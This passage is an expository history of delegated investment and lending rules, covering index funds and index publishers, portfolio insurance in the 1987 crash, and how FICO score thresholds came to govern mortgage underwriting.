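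In the $1,000 billion market above, suppose a new company sells shares worth $10 billion, all to active investors, and the price rises by 10 per cent before the company joins the index. Passive investors then buy their 40 per cent for $4.4 billion instead of the original $4 billion. The extra $0.4 billion raises the active investors' return by about 0.07 percentage points and lowers the passive investors' return by 0.1. Together, these changes offset about a fifth of the 0.9-point gap in fees.

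Pedersen is right that active and passive returns are only roughly equal before costs, and he concludes that active managers as a group can be worth paying something. Whether they are worth what they charge depends on how much passive investors lose by trading, and at least one such cost seems to have shrunk. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2022) found that the price jump when a share joined the S&P 500 fell from over 7 per cent in the 1990s to under 1 per cent in the 2010s, though some of the cost may be hidden if traders guess the additions and buy early. If active investors are taking money from index funds this way, the SPIVA results suggest that little of it reaches savers in ordinary active funds.

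### Who keeps prices informed

An index fund buys a share because it is in the index, whatever its price. If everyone invested this way, nobody would check whether a share was worth its price. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described the underlying problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices could not reflect it. Prices must therefore be wrong by enough to reward the people who gather information.

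Their argument also partly answers the worry about index funds. As fewer investors do research, mistakes in prices grow and research becomes more profitable, which should draw some investors back to it. Active funds' poor results fit this view, since they suggest that the mistakes are still too small for most professionals to exploit after costs. Swedroe thinks beating the market has become harder because index funds have attracted the less-informed investors whom professionals used to profit from.

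In *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025) estimate how far other investors make up for passive ones. They use the holdings of American institutions to measure how strongly each investor responds to a change in a share's price, and how that response depends on other investors. They find that when others become less responsive, an investor trades more aggressively, but this offsets only about two-thirds of the change. For example, if a shift to index funds would by itself have made demand 30 per cent less responsive to price, the final reduction would be around 10 per cent. They estimate that 20 years of growth in passive investing has in fact made demand about 10 per cent less responsive.

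When demand responds less to price, a large purchase or sale moves the price further. The growth of index funds therefore has a drawback, although larger price moves do not establish that prices have become less accurate, which is harder to measure. A saver who chooses an index fund gets the lower fee and is almost unaffected by the drawback herself. Any loss of accuracy affects everybody who uses share prices, including companies deciding whether to raise money. So even if indexing has already gone too far for the market as a whole, she has no reason to leave her fund.

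### The people who write the list

Some index publishers have more discretion than others. The Russell indices of American companies mostly follow a mechanical rule that ranks companies by market value and sets a cutoff. A committee at S&P Dow Jones Indices chooses the members of the S&P 500 from the companies that meet its published tests. Tesla passed the profit test in July 2020, but the committee left it out when changing the list in September and admitted it in December.

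Index publishers can also use the list to influence how companies run themselves. In 2017, after the social media company Snap had sold shares without votes, S&P Dow Jones Indices closed the S&P 500 to new companies with more than one class of shares. It dropped the ban in 2023. (The fund manager, and not the saver, normally votes the shares that an index fund holds.)

In *Steering Capital* (2021), Petry, Fichtner and Heemskerk argue that index publishers once sold information and now exercise private authority over markets, because so much money follows their indices. Three firms, S&P Dow Jones Indices, MSCI and FTSE Russell, dominate the business. Even governments have reason to satisfy them. MSCI refused to add mainland Chinese shares to its emerging-markets index in 2014, 2015 and 2016, citing obstacles to foreign investors, and agreed in 2017 after China had removed some of those obstacles.

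The listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, tested this authority in 2026. Press reports in February said the company's advisers had approached index publishers about adding it to the main indices sooner than their rules allowed. The publishers gave different answers.

- Nasdaq cut the wait for its Nasdaq-100 index, for very large new companies, from at least three months to 15 trading days, as Bloomberg reported in *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* (2026) explains that the remaining wait lets early swings in the price settle and makes buying cheaper for index funds.
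- FTSE Russell began to admit large new companies after their fifth trading day instead of at its next quarterly review, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Gets a Route for Faster FTSE Russell Index Inclusion* (2026).
- S&P Dow Jones Indices had proposed halving the 12-month wait for the S&P 500, and exempting very large companies from its profit test and from the rule that the public must be able to trade at least a tenth of the shares. After a month of consultation it announced in June 2026 that it would change none of these. It did relax the tradable-shares rule for its broadest indices, which are meant to cover the entire market.

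SpaceX began trading on 12 June and joined the Nasdaq-100 in early July, with a weight that J.P. Morgan put at about 1.3 per cent. Every fund that tracks the index had to buy the stock. Savers in those funds who wanted to avoid SpaceX had few options (Quartz, 2026). Savers in S&P 500 funds may not own it for some time, because analysts cited in Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years to Join the S&P 500* (2026) do not expect the company to make an annual profit before 2027.

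Either policy could be defended, since an index that leaves out one of the largest companies represents the market less well, but an early entrant's price may be inflated. Savers did not make the choice. Anyone may answer an S&P consultation, but the committee "is not bound" by the answers. It holds what Hart calls the residual rights, because its published rules leave it free to decide some cases as they arise, such as how quickly to raise a company's weight when early shareholders become free to sell.

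The publishers' main customers are fund managers, who can take their business elsewhere. In 2012 Vanguard announced that it would move 22 funds from MSCI's indices to those of two competitors, largely to save on licence fees. That threat gives publishers more reason to keep their indices cheap and easy to track than to consider which companies savers would like to own.

### Who was in control

For a saver with an S&P 500 index fund in 2008, the five questions have these answers.

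1. Who sets the goal? The fund company, which chose to match the index. The saver picked the fund.
2. Who can change the rule? The committee that runs the index can, without asking the fund or the saver. The fund's board can move to another index, though a fund with "500" in its name would find that awkward.
3. Who can override a single decision? Almost nobody. The manager may delay a trade or hold a sample of the list, but he cannot drop a company because he thinks it overpriced. The committee can keep a company out.
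4. Who can leave, and at what cost? The saver can, as easily as from any other mutual fund. If she moves to another broad index fund, though, she will own mostly the same companies.
5. Who bears the loss? The saver, who in 2008 lost 37 per cent along with the market.

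## Portfolio insurance and the October crash, 1976 to 1987

An index fund does not protect its owner when the whole market falls. Pension funds owe retired workers their money in bad years as well as good ones, so they had reason to want an investment that would rise with shares but stop falling at a chosen point. In the 1980s several firms sold them portfolio insurance, a trading rule that was supposed to do this. Tens of billions of dollars depended on such rules by 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones average of large American companies had its largest one-day percentage fall ever.

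### From option theory to a product

An investor can limit her losses by buying a put option, which is the right to sell shares at a set price up to a set date. If her shares trade at $35, a put at $30 limits her loss to $5 a share plus the cost of the option. If she buys such options regularly, their cost takes up a good part of her return.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options. With their colleague Robert Merton, they showed that, under certain assumptions, an investor could reproduce an option's payoff by holding shares and cash and continually adjusting the mix. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, realised in 1976 that investors could use this method to create their own put option, by selling shares as prices fell and buying them as prices rose.

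In the early 1980s, Leland founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein (LOR) with Mark Rubinstein, a fellow professor, and John O'Brien, who worked in finance. The firm ran the calculations for pension funds and licensed its method to larger companies such as the insurer Aetna. By mid-1987, portfolio insurance covered an estimated $100 billion, according to *Mark Rubinstein*, an obituary Leland wrote for the University of California Academic Senate.

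### How the rule works

LOR's formulas were complicated, but a simpler rule behaves in much the same way. Suppose a fund is worth 100 and its manager never wants it to fall below a floor of 80. The difference, 20, is the cushion. The manager keeps four times the cushion in shares and the rest in cash, so the fund starts with 80 in shares and 20 in cash.

If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund's shareholding drops to 72, its total value to 92 and the cushion to 12. Four times 12 is 48, so the fund has to sell 24 of its 72 in shares. The table continues the example, ignoring interest and trading costs.

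| | Shares before selling | Cash before selling | Whole fund | Cushion | Shares allowed | To sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| After a 10% fall | 72 | 20 | 92 | 12 | 48 | 24 |
| After a second | 43.2 | 44 | 87.2 | 7.2 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| After a third | 25.9 | 58.4 | 84.3 | 4.3 | 17.3 | 8.6 |

By then the market is down 27 per cent and the fund still has 84.3. If it had never sold any shares, it would have 78.3, which is below the floor. If shares instead rise by 10 per cent at the start, the cushion grows to 28. Four times that is more than the fund owns, so it puts all its cash into shares.

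The protection costs money even when it works. If the market falls by 10 per cent and then returns to where it began, a fund that started with 100 in shares and sold 24 worth at the bottom ends with 97.3, while one that did nothing is back at 100. An insured fund loses money this way each time the market dips and recovers.

It also has to sell in time. If shares fall by 10 per cent and then by another 20 per cent, a fund that sells its 24 between the two falls ends with 82.4, while one that has not yet sold ends with 77.6, which is below its floor.

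### What the pension funds bought

Aetna called its version "guaranteed equity management" and advertised "absolute limits on downside exposure". One of its managers, Ralph Tate, said a client who chose a floor of zero return would never "have to go to his pension committee and explain losses". *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance* (Burr, 1997) took these advertisements from a forthcoming book by Bruce Jacobs, an investment manager who had opposed the product before the crash. Aetna also boasted of ten years of results, which were simulated.

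Tate's remark suggests that protection from blame was part of the appeal. Vendors also pointed to a new accounting rule that would make swings in a pension fund's value more visible in the employer's profits. Fashion probably helped too. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, counted six references to portfolio insurance in business periodicals in 1985 and 41 in 1986. The theory had been available since the early 1970s, so he thought the late rush looked more like a fad than a response to an invention. But the delay was partly practical, because the cheapest way to carry out the strategy did not exist until 1982.

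In 1982, exchanges introduced stock index futures, contracts whose value rises and falls with an index such as the S&P 500. A fund that sells futures gains on them when the market drops, which offsets the losses on its shares. This lets the fund reduce its risk quickly without selling the shares. Several large portfolio insurance vendors had permission to trade only futures, not their clients' shares.

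Some pension funds responded to this protection by taking more risk. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash for President Reagan. It found that funds adopting portfolio insurance typically put more money into shares as the market rose, expecting to be able to sell quickly.

### Why it could not work for everyone

A single fund with 24 to sell can usually find buyers without moving the price much. The task force put the total under portfolio insurance at $60 billion to $90 billion and found that a typical formula required sales of over 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall. Even on the lower total, that meant at least $12 billion of sales, more than half the value of all shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange on 19 October, a record day. Other investors would have to supply that money while prices were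 falling. Bargain hunters need time to work out what a company is worth, and they had very little because the insured funds' formulas required them to sell quickly.

The option formula was based on the assumptions that prices move in small steps and that its users do not affect prices. MacKenzie and Bamford argue that using the formula on this scale undermined both assumptions. The main S&P 500 futures contract fell by 29 per cent on 19 October. Under the standard assumptions, the probability of such a fall was about 1 in 10^160.

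Leland later examined the problem with Gerard Gennotte in a 1990 paper. According to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, the paper showed that insured funds holding 5 per cent of the market could set off a 30 per cent fall if nobody else knew the funds planned to sell. Other traders would probably mistake the sales for a sign of bad news and lower their own estimates. The insured share in 1987 was smaller, around 2 per cent by the task force's figures. The economist Merton Miller suggested that announcing the sales in advance might have brought in buyers sooner, but it might also have encouraged others to sell first.

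### The week of 19 October

Disappointing trade figures and a bill to end tax breaks for financing corporate takeovers started the fall on Wednesday 14 October. By Friday evening the market had lost about 10 per cent. Portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion of the $12 billion that their formulas required, so they went into the weekend with large sales still to make, like the fund above that had not yet sold. One client that had followed every instruction learned that it should sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday. Several aggressive trading firms expected these sales and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

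On Monday the Dow fell by 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of just under $21 billion sold on the New York Stock Exchange. In the futures market in Chicago, insurers sold the equivalent of another $4 billion. Traders known as index arbitrageurs bought some of these futures, which had become cheaper than the shares, while selling shares, so the selling spread to New York.

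Even this was a small fraction of the sales the formulas required, which the task force estimated at $20 billion to $30 billion over those few days. LOR's futures trader told his bosses that prices would "go to zero" if he tried to make all of his required sales.

The best-known seller was the General Motors pension fund, whose portfolio insurance Wells Fargo Investment Advisors ran. From about 10:30 the fund sold shares in thirteen blocks of just under $100 million each, almost $1.1 billion in total. The selling stopped at about two o'clock, although by one account Wells Fargo had another 27 million of the fund's shares to sell before the close. The magazine Financial History (2018) could not establish who decided to stop. Gordon Binns, who ran the pension fund, never talked about his decisions that afternoon, and Wells Fargo's portfolio insurance specialists never admitted any concern.

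A detail in the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) suggests that the fund itself was in charge. The report attributes over two-thirds of the day's portfolio insurance sales of shares to a single pension fund with a "self-directed" strategy. It does not name the fund, but General Motors' thirteen blocks, of about two million shares each, come to roughly that proportion.

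The Dow climbed back to 2,000 by 2:45 and then lost almost 300 points before the close. Index arbitrage had slowed at about the time the General Motors sales stopped, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the brief recovery.

### How much of the fall did it cause?

The task force said portfolio insurance played a leading part in the crash. In its account, bad news lowered prices, insured funds sold futures in response, arbitrageurs passed the selling on to the stock market, and the lower share prices required the funds to sell more. Critics called this the cascade theory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was more cautious but still called futures-related strategies "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines", in a passage Shiller quotes.

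The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) staff doubted the theory. They found that the insurers' heaviest selling did not come when futures prices fell most. They also argued that mechanical selling should have pushed prices only temporarily below what investors thought shares were worth. But a week later, with index arbitrage almost at a standstill, the Dow was only 55 points above Monday's close. The staff instead blamed a "massive change in investors' perceptions".

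The CFTC staff's figures for the insurers' share of trading also look much lower than the task force's. The staff put hedging by institutions, most of it portfolio insurance, at 20 per cent of S&P 500 futures trading on 19 October and 30 per cent the next day. The task force put portfolio insurance at over 40 per cent on the 19th. Most of that gap arises because the task force left the exchange's own market makers out of the day's total trading, though both counted around 33,000 contracts.

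The economist Peter Fortune reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in 1993. One study he cites found that falls in futures prices came before falls in share prices, as the cascade theory implies, but that falls in share prices did not lead to further falls in futures. Delays in reporting share trades that day make this result less certain. Another study found that markets fell in all 22 countries it covered that October, and that the size of the fall was not clearly related to whether a country had index futures or options. American portfolio insurance is therefore unlikely to explain all of these falls.

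Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash and found that 5.5 per cent of institutions used portfolio insurance, while 10.2 per cent had some policy of selling after losses. Among wealthy individuals, who had no portfolio insurance program, 10.1 per cent also had such a policy. He concluded that many insured funds might have sold even without the insurance. But his survey counted institutions rather than dollars, and a handful of very large institutions did much of the selling on 19 October.

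Prices after the crash give a rough idea of how much of the fall was temporary. The Dow lost 769 points between 13 and 19 October and later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, recovering between a fifth and a third of the loss. Federal Reserve support and company share buybacks may account for some of that recovery. Portfolio insurance probably made the fall faster and deeper, but the market would have dropped a long way without it.

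### Did the floors hold?

Rubinstein wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988) that most programs stayed above their minimum returns but that many did worse than expected. The programs relied on low trading costs and on prices that moved without jumps, and the crash removed both. Jacobs claimed that these minimums failed everywhere, and that insured funds then missed much of the recovery over the next two years. Neither was a neutral judge, since Rubinstein had sold the product and Jacobs had campaigned against it.

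Rubinstein's version is plausible for funds that were already well protected. He thought that funds that had hedged about half their portfolio before the crash had probably done better than the more aggressive ones. Funds that were behind with their sales were in much more danger. Either way, Aetna was not justified in using the word "absolute".

### The clients take over

Many pension funds stopped following their programs during the crash. The CFTC staff interviewed several managers. One had sold futures until it reached the exchange's position limit. A large client then ended its program, but later told the manager to resume selling until half the client's portfolio was covered. A second fund stopped around noon on Monday because futures seemed far too cheap and it could not trust the reported share prices. A small fund made most of its required sales on Monday but bought futures on Tuesday,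 reducing its cover from about 85 per cent to 40.

They could do this mainly because each sale was a separate transaction and the client still owned the portfolio. No law or trading partner required pension funds to use portfolio insurance, so a fund could withdraw its instructions at once. Most programs also adjusted their positions daily or a few times a day, which left hours to reconsider. Some later automated crashes were over in minutes.

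The clients also knew enough to disagree. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal's right to decide matters only when she has information of her own. Pension fund managers traded shares professionally, and they could see that futures were selling at a large discount and ask whether protection was worth that price. A lender checking a single credit score has no comparison as obvious.

Whether managers were right to stop selling depended on the hour. An S&P 500 futures contract sold for about 257 at noon on Monday and 201.50 at the close. The index stood at 249.16 when the contract expired on 18 December, so selling at noon turned out slightly better than holding on, while selling at the close was a costly mistake. Nobody could know this on the day, and a manager who stopped selling risked losing more pension money if prices kept falling. But their disobedience probably helped the market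 as a whole, because it left billions of dollars of shares and futures unsold.

It is unclear how many clients gave up portfolio insurance for good. LOR later developed the SuperTrust, a fund whose investors could buy protection against losses without anyone having to sell into a falling market.

### The first circuit breakers

Exchanges had improvised trading halts during the crash. On Tuesday 20 October the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in S&P 500 futures at 12:15. The Dow rose 125 points over the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. The task force recommended planned halts, known as circuit breakers. According to the Chicago Fed, a working group of regulators then proposed stopping trade for an hour after a 250-point fall in the Dow and for two hours after a 400-point fall. In 1988 the exchanges adopted rules that would halt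 the stock, futures and options markets together.

Supporters hoped that a trading halt would give buyers time to assess prices. But Fortune noted that investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins. Jacobs pointed out that the weekend before 19 October had been a long pause in trading and had not calmed investors.

The rules were first used on 27 October 1997. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) records that trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow had fallen 350 points, but that the Dow still ended the day down 554. Because the Dow had risen so much since 1988, 350 points was a fall of only about 4.5 per cent. Current rules use percentages instead, and halt trading when the S&P 500 has fallen by 7, 13 and 20 per cent, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*.

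Circuit breakers let an exchange override every investor's decision at once, whether a person or a program made it. They also make portfolio insurance less dependable, because an insured fund cannot sell while trading is halted.

### Who was in control

For a pension fund with portfolio insurance in October 1987, the five questions have these answers.

1. Who sets the goal? The pension fund, which chooses its floor.
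2. Who can change the rule? The vendor designs the formula. The fund can choose a different floor or tell the vendor how much of the portfolio to protect.
3. Who can override a single decision? The fund can, by telling the vendor to stop selling, and several did so. An exchange can also prevent a sale by limiting the fund's futures position or, since 1988, by halting the whole market.
4. Who can leave, and at what cost? The fund can leave at once, but in a falling market it gives up its protection when it most needs it.
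5. Who bears the loss? The pension fund, and the employer that has to make up any shortfall. Other shareholders also lose if the fund's sales push prices down, although they never chose the program.

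## The credit score becomes a condition of getting a mortgage, 1989 to 2008

The pension funds that abandoned portfolio insurance in October 1987 could do so because no trading partner required it. American mortgage lenders lost that kind of freedom in the 1990s. At the start of the decade, each lender decided whether to use credit scores, and few did. By the end, lenders that wanted to sell their loans to the two largest buyers had to obtain scores calculated by a formula they could not see, and to examine low-scoring applicants more closely.

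### One score for every lender

Fair, Isaac built each of its early scorecards from one lender's records, for that lender's use. In 1989 it introduced a general score, now called the FICO score, based on the files of the national credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and payments (Zhao, *Underwriting*). By 1991 all three bureaus offered the score.

The score ranks people by how likely they are to have credit trouble, from a missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Nearly everyone scores between 500 and 800. The formula uses only the credit bureau's file, so it leaves out income and savings. Fair, Isaac licensed the software to the bureaus, which sold the scores to lenders. A finance company in 1980 could see how many points each fact about an applicant earned on its own scorecard, but a lender that bought a FICO score could not see this breakdown.

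Bank regulators gave lenders a reason to prefer the shared score. According to a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guide quoted in Bhide (2017), examiners did "not need to obtain more information about the scoring system" if a lender used a generic score. A lender's own model could raise questions about discrimination, because facts such as wealth and education may improve predictions but also tend to vary with race or sex. The shared score was therefore easier to defend, even where a custom model would have predicted a lender's losses better.

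### The two buyers set their terms

Mortgage lenders often sell their loans to raise money for new ones. The largest buyers are Fannie Mae, which Congress created in 1938 and transferred to private shareholders in 1968, and Freddie Mac, which Congress created in 1970 to compete with it. Both buy loans up to a size limit and turn many of them into securities, which entitle investors to the borrowers' payments. They also guarantee those payments, so they lose money when borrowers default. By 1993, about 65 per cent of new American mortgage lending, measured by value, ended up in securities of some kind.

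Until the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mainly set maximums, such as limits on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, or on monthly payments relative to the borrower's income. Underwriters, the employees who decide whether a loan is acceptable, used their judgement in borderline cases. But few underwriters saw enough defaults to learn whether, say, a large down payment made up for heavy debts, because mortgage defaults are rare, as Foote, Loewenstein and Willen point out in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had records of far more loans than any single lender, and their researchers found that FICO scores predicted mortgage defaults well.

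In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders, asking them to add the credit score to their usual review of an applicant's credit history. The letter, quoted in Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, divided applicants into three groups.

| FICO score | What the lender had to do |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | A "basic" review to confirm that the applicant was willing to repay |
| 620 to 660 | A "comprehensive" review of the whole credit history |
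| Below 620 | A "particularly detailed" review, treating the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay unless there were extenuating circumstances |

Fannie Mae soon adopted the same thresholds. According to an account that Bubb and Kaufman cite, it had little choice, because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had already turned down. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* describes the letter in which Fannie Mae told lenders of its plans. In it, Fannie Mae warned them not to sell it riskier loans than they sold to Freddie Mac. It also promised not to use scores against them when reviewing loans it had bought until they had had time to adopt scoring themselves. The newspaper concluded that lenders had no "genuine alternatives".

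Neither company refused loans to borrowers with scores below 620. An underwriter could approve an applicant with a score of 600 if other facts made up for it, and Fannie Mae set no minimum score until 2008. But the companies' contracts required lenders to follow the guidelines. Mortgage buyers commonly checked samples of the loans they had bought. If a loan broke the rules, they could make the lender buy it back, or they could stop doing business with that lender.

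A lender that disagreed with the guidelines could apply its own standard and keep its loans, but it would have had to fund each mortgage itself for up to thirty years and bear any losses. Lenders that depended on selling loans effectively had to follow the buyers' standard.

### Underwriting by software

Both companies also released automated underwriting systems to lenders in 1995. A lender entered the credit score, the size of the loan, the value of the house, and the applicant's income and debts, and the program returned a recommendation. The recommendation was "accept" or "caution" in Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and "approve" or "refer" in Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. A "caution" or "refer" meant that a person had to examine the application, not that it was rejected.

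An "accept" was usually final. Roger Smith of Compass Bank in Alabama said in American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Sees Wider Use of Credit Scoring* that underwriters "do not have to look at every file as closely" if the score is good enough. They could spend the time saved on difficult cases, but a mistaken "accept" was less likely to be noticed.

The programs estimated risk on a continuous scale, so one point of credit score should have made almost no difference. But Freddie Mac executives told Bubb and Kaufman that the thresholds were in the code. Extra rules applied to scores below 620, and an applicant with 619 was noticeably more likely to get a "refer" than a similar one with 620.

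Lenders were slow to adopt the software. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) collects accounts from the trade press of the time. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995, and one lender saw no net saving after fees. Neither company accepted the other's approvals, so a lender that wanted to offer a loan to both had to pay for both programs. Most early adopters chose the program of the company that already bought most of their loans, which tied them more closely to that company.

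In the first half of 1997 lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either program. Use rose sharply in 1998, when falling interest rates led many borrowers to refinance and lenders would otherwise have had to hire many more underwriters. By 2001 the share was just over 60 per cent. Many lenders also used the programs for loans they meant to keep, and private buyers of mortgages often insisted that lenders use them.

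### Faster, more accurate and fairer?

Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, argued for the new methods in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. She said they made underwriting cheaper, more consistent and fairer. She estimated that saving $400 in up-front costs would raise the number of African Americans who qualified for a mortgage by 8 per cent. She also said Loan Prospector predicted repayment equally well for black, Hispanic and white borrowers.

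Louise Beyler's case was another example of the software's appeal. She was self-employed in Georgia, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a house for $105,500. The payments would take nearly 45 per cent of her income, which many lenders would have considered too much. With automated underwriting, she was approved in three days.

Loan Prospector made lending modestly faster. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared its early users with similar lenders that had neither program. Among the early users, the time from application to completed loan fell by about four days, and rejected applicants heard about eleven days sooner. Much of the work of completing a mortgage was evidently in steps the program did not automate.

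Zhao reports that in the two companies' own experiments, the models predicted defaults better than human underwriters did, provided that the lender entered correct information. The companies had built the models and wanted lenders to use them, but they also had to cover the losses on loans they bought, which gave them a good reason to want accurate predictions.

The new rules did let people borrow more. Underwriters had usually kept an applicant's total debt payments below 36 per cent of income, but Loan Prospector sometimes accepted 72 per cent. At first it did so mostly for applicants with good scores, large down payments or savings. Foote and colleagues consider this change sensible because borrowers tend to default after losing income later, so income at the time of the loan predicts default poorly.

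Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured the effect by comparing lenders that used the two programs. Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules from the start, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mainly automated Fannie Mae's existing rules. Both groups of lenders had new software, so any difference between them should reflect the rules. Among borrowers with similar incomes in the same postal area, Loan Prospector lenders increased the share of loans above two and a half times income by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 22 per cent.

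Borrowers at all income levels took out larger loans, so low earners gained no special advantage. House prices also rose faster where Loan Prospector lenders had more of the market. An extra 4.4 percentage points of market share was associated with prices 1.8 per cent higher by 1996, so part of the benefit of easier credit went to sellers instead of buyers. Prices in different counties also began to move more closely together where lenders in both used the same program. A change to rules that hundreds of lenders follow affects all their customers at once.

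Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest that automated underwriting may have contributed to the early part of the housing boom that ended in 2007. Foote and colleagues doubt it. They think the looser rules mainly helped people such as young graduates, whose incomes were likely to rise, and that the boom came from a widespread belief that house prices would keep going up.

### The line at 620

After 2000, investment banks bought growing numbers of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) and turned them into securities without a government-backed guarantee. Subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. Many of these loans were "low-documentation", meaning the borrower gave little or no proof of income or savings. Defaults rose quickly from 2005, and economists asked whether lenders had stopped checking borrowers because they no longer expected to bear the losses.

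This is hard to test, because the loans that lenders sell may differ in other ways from those they keep. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) tried to test it at the 620 threshold. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky. But if investors were more willing to buy loans at 621, a lender would have less reason to check the borrower with the higher score carefully. They looked for signs of this in more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold.

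"Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" found more than twice as many low-documentation loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to those just below. The loans just above the line should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years. The average default rate was 5 per cent, and the gap was 10 to 25 per cent of that, or roughly one extra default for every 100 to 200 loans. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loan more easily. Loans with full documentation had a similar threshold at 600 but no gap in defaults. This fits the explanation, since lenders had less left to find out about those borrowers.

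Bubb and Kaufman accepted that lenders were checking applicants above the line less closely but disputed the reason. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had told lenders to examine applicants below 620 more closely, so lenders would have done so whether or not they expected to sell the loan. Such a rule can also make financial sense. Suppose that a detailed review costs $400 and identifies a fifth of the applicants who would default, and that each default costs $40,000. At a score where 5 per cent of applicants would default, reviewing 100 of them costs $40,000 and prevents one default, so the lender breaks even. Reviews save money only below that score. Even if the lender keeps every loan, 5 of every 100 loans just above the line go bad, compared with 4 of every 99 just below it.

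Of the two explanations for the gap, only easier selling predicts that the share of loans that lenders sold should jump at 620. Keys and colleagues could not test this with their main data, which contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman's data also included loans that lenders had kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from about 23 per cent, while the share sold barely changed. The thresholds also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market.

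Keys and colleagues answered that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets and so hidden the jump in private sales. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) reported that both the share of loans sold and how long they took to sell affected screening in low-documentation subprime lending. Bubb and Kaufman found that at least 18 per cent of the loans in their sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the markets were not fully separate.

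Their objection is strong. Because the guidelines told lenders to change their behaviour at 620, the gap there cannot establish that selling loans made lenders careless. The objection leaves open whether selling loans made them careless in other ways. On either account, a number that Freddie Mac had put in a letter in 1995 determined how closely lenders across the country examined an applicant, even for loans that neither company would ever buy.

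### When lenders adapt to the model

The poor performance of the statistical models is better evidence that selling loans changed lending. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, such as what a loan officer learns in an interview about an applicant whose employer is about to close. Investors who buy thousands of loans cannot verify what the officer heard, so they pay the same price for any two loans with the same recorded facts. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore has little reason to pay for the interview.

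The share of subprime loans that lenders sold as securities rose from about 30 per cent in 1997 to almost 85 per cent in 2006. Interest rates also came to depend more on recorded facts, as we would expect if soft information, which lenders don't record, was disappearing. The credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006.

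Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders still kept most of the loans they made, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted within two years, more than twice the share the model predicted. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores or small down payments, about whom soft information would have been most useful. As a check, they fitted a model to earlier low-documentation loans and used it to predict defaults on those from 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero.

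Falling house prices explain part of the model's failure to predict defaults on loans made in 2005 and 2006. Rajan and colleagues tried to exclude this effect by giving the model later house prices, which no lender could have known. The table shows by how many percentage points, on average, the actual default rate exceeded the predicted rate.

| Model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
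| Fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted with all loans up to the previous year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices included | 4.9 | 6.1 |

About half of the refitted model's error remained after the adjustment. Loans made between 2001 and 2004 also defaulted more than predicted, although house prices were still rising.

Rajan and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship estimated from past behaviour can break down when people change their behaviour in response to a new policy. In the 1990s a borrower with a score of 600 and a mortgage had usually passed two tests, the score and the loan officer's own enquiries. Her good record partly reflected those enquiries, but the model was fitted only to the facts in the data. When lenders stopped making enquiries, a score of 600 no longer indicated the same risk. Durand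 had seen this danger in 1941 in formulas fitted only to approved loans.

Some borrowers and brokers also adapted by lying. Zhao describes brokers who invented incomes and appraisers who inflated house values so that an application would pass. The program relied on the lender's data, so it could not correct for this.

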